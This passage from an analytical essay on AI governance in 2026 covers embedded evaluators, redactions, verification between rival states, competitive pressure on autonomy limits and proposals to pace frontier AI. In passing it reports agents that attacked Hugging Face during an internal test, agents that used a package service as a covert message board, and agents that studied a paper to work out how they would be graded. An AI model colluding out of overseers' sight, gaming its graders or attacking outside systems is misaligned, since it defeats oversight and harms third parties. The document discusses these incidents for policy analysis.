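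Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. By 4 December, Apollo Research was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

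Independence depends on money and personal ties. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no payment for its assessments either, although companies supply access to their models. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

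Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

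Gyges is right about authority. A bank supervisor has legal power, while a company can dismiss a voluntary evaluator. But the charge that METR is no meaningful check goes too far. Withdrawing access or refusing to show grader code is more embarrassing for a company when an evaluator can publish that it did so. That pressure seems worth having even if the evaluator is too friendly with the company's staff.

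Neither Amodei's description of the role nor Transluce's terms include a power to stop a training run. Transluce can take disputes about access, redactions and other conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. In June 2026, an evaluator at OpenAI might have noticed agents using the package service as a message board, but responders already knew about this, and the evaluator could only have urged the staff to act. A legal power to suspend the run would have been more useful in that case, if the evaluator was willing to use it on incomplete evidence.

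*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for a law, including embedded evaluators. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### Secrecy

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both apply to rewards. A list of rewards and penalties like Cursor's helps a competitor build a similar agent. Publishing a grader could also help future models learn to fool it, since the agents in July had read the public paper on their own test and drawn conclusions from it about how OpenAI would grade them.

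The usual compromise is to show the evaluator the evidence and publish only the conclusions, so it matters who controls the redactions. Anthropic's categories for redaction include customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. METR had already done similar work when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted original and judged both the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them (METR, 2026).

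Redactions seem to remove more of the important evidence as the questions get closer to training. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR found that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions noted in the report. In METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research and development at Anthropic, however, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An assessment of reward functions would probably resemble the second assessment more than the first.

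Apollo Research can't publish a finding based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake, but decisions that never reached the code may exist only in employees' memories, so Apollo may be unable to establish them independently.

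Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the more basic objection that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't verify this the way an auditor verifies accounts. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't check the evaluator's judgement or use the evidence to develop better standards.

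The objection is strong for a question like whether training encourages subversion, but weaker for narrow facts about rewards. For example, whether a grader received the reasoning text has a definite answer. A company could let an evaluator publish that answer, along with the number of attempts checked, without revealing any of the code. Compliance with rules that depend on such facts would be much easier to check.

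### Agreements between rival states

An agreement between rival states would have to work without goodwill. An American company can invite METR in and trust it with trade secrets, but China and the United States would be very unlikely to give each other's inspectors the code that trains their best models, because inspectors who understood the code could pass the ideas to developers at home.

Inspectors would also have to assume that a government would deliberately deceive them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a cloud company's many customers might all be working for one actor, which could split a forbidden training run among them. Kimpson's silent failure is a serious problem here because a state would have the motive and the means to corrupt the first recording. Inspectors could make that recording on their own chips, as an earlier proposal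 cited by Kimpson suggests, but the results would have to hold for the other side's hardware. Certificates from the chips would help only if each side trusted that nobody had altered the chips, and inspectors would get no certificates from a data centre they didn't know about.

To check rewards, a sealed computer that both sides had examined might scan the grader code for a forbidden input and report only whether it found one. This would keep the code secret, but inspectors would still need proof that the scanned code was the code that ran. Repeating some of the training steps inside the same computer could provide that proof, but it would require letting the rival's machine handle the model's weights. A state that regards those weights as a military secret would probably refuse.

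States could therefore verify limits on computing power much sooner than limits on rewards. Limits on autonomy look hardest to verify, because an army could change an agent's permissions within seconds of an inspector's departure without using more computing power. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls on chips, and welcomes the steps the two countries have taken towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a realistic place to start because it requires no inspection, but each side would learn only about incidents the other chose to report.

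## Whether limits can survive competition

Even if inspectors can check a limit, developers have to be willing to keep it when their rivals might not. The usual argument that they won't has four steps:

1. More autonomous systems are more useful.
2. Whoever grants more autonomy therefore gains an advantage.
3. Rivals follow so that they don't fall behind.
4. No one can hold back alone, because the others would just move ahead.

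The argument applies to rewards too. A developer that replaces outcome rewards with step-by-step approval, as MONA requires, may end up with a less capable agent than a rival that doesn't.

### Why agents tend to beat tools

The best-known case for the first step is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. It argues that agents will be more economically competitive and more intelligent than "tool AIs", which only provide answers and leave people to decide whether to act on them.

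The economic argument is that people become the slowest part of the process. Suppose the coding agent takes 50 minutes to make a repair and a programmer takes 10 minutes to review it. Dropping the review makes the job 1.2 times as fast. If a newer agent needs only 5 minutes, dropping the review makes the job three times as fast, so the temptation to drop it grows as agents improve. People may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

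But review can also save time by catching errors. If 2% of repairs contain a serious error that takes 20 hours to fix, a reviewer who catches half of these errors saves 12 minutes per repair on average, slightly more time than the review takes. A reviewer who catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, saves about 3 minutes, and a company would do better without the review. Competition therefore threatens careless oversight more than careful oversight, at least when the company itself bears the losses from errors.

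Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not learned this.

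This second argument is also a weaker objection to limits on autonomy than it might seem. Many of the actions Gwern lists, such as deciding which examples to study or how long to think, take place inside a computation or during training. A developer can allow all of these in a sandbox and still restrict what the finished agent does to other people's files and servers.

For software, the evidence from 2026 mostly supports Gwern's economic argument. Anthropic's engineers produced far more code once Claude could run it, and many users now let coding agents work without approving each action. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that developers build agents because their users want them.

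### Where unreliable agents may be refused

The second step, that whoever grants more autonomy benefits, is weaker where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that safety already limits how fast people adopt AI for important decisions. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk of crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

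One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. A hospital that gave such a tool the power to choose treatments would have gained no advantage over its rivals.

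Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem a "capability-reliability gap". AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned its games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement had to be safe enough to try on real roads before it could produce data for the next one. Regulators can also add limits after an accident. They introduced new curbs on trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed.

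Evidence from 2026 weakens two of this account's predictions, though neither has clearly failed. *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A critique, *AI is not normal technology*, singles out these predictions as vulnerable. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, although giving to charity is at most a mild case of acting against one's interests. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that the best forecasting bots statistically tied with a team of ten professionals.

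The argument about reliability has held up better. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan write that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Kapoor and his colleagues still expect organisations to change more slowly than the technology.

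However, slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from what happens inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks come mainly from deployment, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test. A hospital can refuse an unreliable agent, but it has no say over the agents an AI company uses for its own research.

### General ability from limited services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questions whether general ability requires a general agent. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task with limited time and resources. Some of the services develop new ones, so together they could do almost anything people asked without any single system pursuing a broad goal. If a program had a bug, one service might find it, a second write a fix, a third test the fix and a fourth look for security problems. A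 programmer would then decide whether to use the result.

If customers found narrow AI tools as good as general agents, the competition argument would fail at its first step. Gwern's essay lists Drexler's report as the opposing view, that these tools win economically despite the advantages of agency. Drexler doesn't dismiss concerns about agents, though. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a passage describing the importance of those concerns as "assumed, not debated". The same post argues that anyone who can build well-behaved AI from tools could probably build a misaligned agent with the same methods.

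So far, the market has moved more toward general agents than Drexler's account suggests. People use one model to find a fault, repair it and test the repair. Some products include parts of what he described, though these usually run on general models rather than narrow systems. Claude Code, for example, uses a second model only to check actions.

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents each had a single task, much like limited services, but became dangerous together once they could exchange messages. A developer who relies on limited services must therefore also limit how those services communicate, and check that the limit works.

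### Two developers and a temptation

The last two steps, that rivals follow and that no one can hold back alone, depend on what each developer gains and loses. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep strict limits on their agents or relax them. The table gives invented annual profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B keeps limits | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps limits | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
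| A relaxes | 14, 5 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps its limits, A earns 14 by relaxing its own and 10 by keeping them. If B relaxes its limits, A earns 8 by relaxing its own and 5 by keeping them. Relaxing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both relax and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their limits.

Liability can change the result. Suppose relaxing the limits creates a 1% chance each year of $500 billion in damage, and courts would make the responsible developer pay for it. That costs the developer an average of $5 billion a year, so relaxing alone earns $9 billion instead of $14 billion, and relaxing when the rival has also relaxed earns $3 billion instead of $8 billion. Keeping the limits is then better whatever the rival does. Any average cost above $4 billion a year would have the same effect.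 But if the developer could pay no more than $100 billion before going bankrupt, its average cost would be only $1 billion a year, and it would still relax its limits.

Customer demand can have a similar effect. If customers who care about safety move $5 billion of profit from a developer that relaxes its limits to one that doesn't, a developer that relaxes alone earns $9 billion and one that holds back alone earns $10 billion. People pay extra for safer cars, but they also ride in them. Much of the harm from an agent may fall on strangers, as it did on Hugging Face. Customers will probably reward a developer much more for an agent that doesn't delete their files than for one that doesn't attack other companies.

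The developers could also promise to keep their limits for as long as inspections show that the other does. A developer that cheats earns 14 until its rival finds out, and 8 from then on. Let n be the number of months before discovery, and δ the weight the developer gives to each month compared with the one before. Cheating doesn't pay if

14(1 − δⁿ) + 8δⁿ ≤ 10

which means that δⁿ must be at least two-thirds. With δ = 0.97, inspectors have about 13 months to discover the cheating. With δ = 0.9, they have only about three. A developer that expects the race to be over soon will give little weight to later profits, so inspections have to be faster when AI is advancing faster.

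All of this assumes that company leaders care only about profit. Suppose they also fear a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, and this fear lowers each leader's payoff by 5 if either developer relaxes its limits. Each then gets 10 if both hold back and 9 from relaxing alone, so neither wants to relax first. But if one relaxes, the other gets 3 by following and 0 by holding back. Such leaders would keep their limits if they trusted each other to do the same, but not alone, so they would need reliable inspections much more than punishments.

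Rivals can also copy restraint. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that when people joined the company because of some responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few had done so, those companies usually became much more interested in the practice. He is praising his own strategy, but OpenAI did announce embedded evaluators a few weeks after Anthropic began hosting them. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

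### Losing influence without deciding to

Millions of businesses deciding how much work to give to AI can't negotiate with one another the way two developers can. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society through many such decisions, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The argument starts from why economies and governments serve people fairly well today. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also depend on their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A government that needs workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits, that reason would be much weaker.

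A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. Companies that profit from AI can then spend money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for governments to slow the process.

People could lose influence without getting poorer, so they might not notice for a long time. Suppose the economy triples while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 20%. Workers as a group earn as much as before, but their influence over what the economy produces falls with their share. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme scenario, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

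The argument explains well why making each AI system obey its user might not be enough, since every user could be under pressure to delegate more. It is much less certain that users would end up delegating everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Slow adoption would also give voters time to react while governments still depend on them. There are signs of such a reaction in the United States, where Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), public policy professor Shobita Parthasarathy said that voters had used the midterm elections to show they were "unhappy about AI".

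### Attempts to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a reader who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off. Another commenter liked the idea but didn't know how anyone would measure the speed limit.

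Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, took up the idea on 12 September in the first of his two essays on pacing. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

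Other company heads agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman also endorsed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Musk's support was surprising. In June, Scientific American had quoted a sceptic who said of an earlier Anthropic proposal that Musk "would never slow down".

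Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
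3. Companies host embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement. For example, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Further rules moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, and delayed training its next model from November to January. These steps and OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training after the July incident weaken the claim that no one can hold back alone, but they are small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months. During the wait,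 researchers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gets a similar result for waits of 60 to 90 days, but estimates that delaying the training run would delay superintelligence by only two or three days.

Both estimates use a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. But if they are roughly right, the waiting period would provide only about a third of the shorter delay that Amodei hoped for.

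Support from other companies has been broad but vague. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Hassabis supported the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep people in control of AI. The same week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". None of this commits anyone to Amodei's five elements, and eleven weeks after his first essay there were still no new laws. A professor at Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any law Congress passed.

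Trump's adviser David Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but small ones can't. A $20 million assessment would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% from one that earns $50 million. This objection is strong against rules for every custom model a business builds, but much weaker against rules for frontier models alone, which cost far more than $20 million to train.

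In September, Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would prove their motives. A refusal wouldn't prove much, because a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe might still refuse to slow down alone, as in the last version of the two-developer example. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a better reason for suspicion. He accepts that competition is dangerous and wants regulation, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed how to regulate it. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't justify having no rules.

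### Whether to pause completely

Some researchers think slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic's 14 days amount to slowing to about 85 km/h. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

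Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he believes developers can build it safely, and he thinks it will bring enormous benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has personal experience of the harm delay can do. People could still use existing models during a pause on developing new ones, but any cures that depend on better models would come later.

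The disagreement is largely about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. If Lifland is right, the United States can't gain enough time by itself, because its lead over China is far shorter. A pause would then be worthwhile mainly for reaching an agreement. If Amodei is right, a slowdown might be enough, but even a year or two may be more than the lead allows.

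### China and open models

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. The lead is probably months rather than years. If it were six months, American developers could stay ahead after the four-month delay that a 60-day wait might cause, but not after an extra year. Each delay would also use up part of the lead, so a four-month delay would leave two months for anything that went wrong later.

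To widen the lead, Amodei would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, and protect model weights and research secrets. He would also crack down on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). These measures may conflict with his hope of cooperating with China on safety, because a government that thinks its rival wants to keep it behind has less reason to trust an offer to slow down together. Lifland's pause would be a more convincing signal, but it would also do more harm if China ignored it. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind in China.

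Models with openly released weights would remain a problem even if the two governments agreed. No one can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and those people can remove its safeguards, give it any permissions they like and train it further on their own rewards. An agreement with China might stop future releases from there, but developers in other countries also release weights.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, June 2026) that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Governments might have to license models, restrict open releases and even limit paid access to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation. A single discovery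 that made training much cheaper could still defeat these measures.

They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from any source. For example, laboratories that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and governments could help hospitals and power companies find and fix weaknesses in their software. This seems worth doing whatever happens to the other proposals, because it also protects against agents that rules fail to constrain. It would help much less if agents became better at finding weaknesses than defenders are at fixing them.

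Open weights are a smaller obstacle to limits on training than to limits on use. Making a downloaded model much more capable takes large amounts of computing power, so governments could still slow the development of the strongest models even with little control over how people use models that have already been released.

### Who could keep which limits

A company can keep limits on its own if they cost little or protect its business. It can narrow its agents' access, strengthen its sandboxes, run monitors on every training run and keep reasoning text out of the reward. The monitors are probably the most expensive of these, but OpenAI judged them worthwhile after July. A company can also wait briefly before using a new model in its research. It would probably abandon a long wait, or a reward rule that made its agents clearly worse, if its rivals didn't follow.

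A country can apply such limits to all developers in its territory, so that none loses business to another by complying. It could require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, make developers pay for harm to strangers, and impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. It could also require human approval for irreversible actions in hospitals or power stations, because foreign developers selling agents there would have to follow the same rule. The United States could probably sustain all of these limits, since even the longest delay would use up only part of its lead. A smaller country could control how people use agents within its borders, but would have little influence on how the strongest agents are trained.

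A pause of several years, or a lasting ban on long-term planning agents above some level of capability, would need an agreement that included at least the United States and China to sustain it. Strict limits on military agents would also need such an agreement, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The agreement would be easiest to keep if it limited computing power, which inspectors can check more easily than an agent's permissions or rewards.
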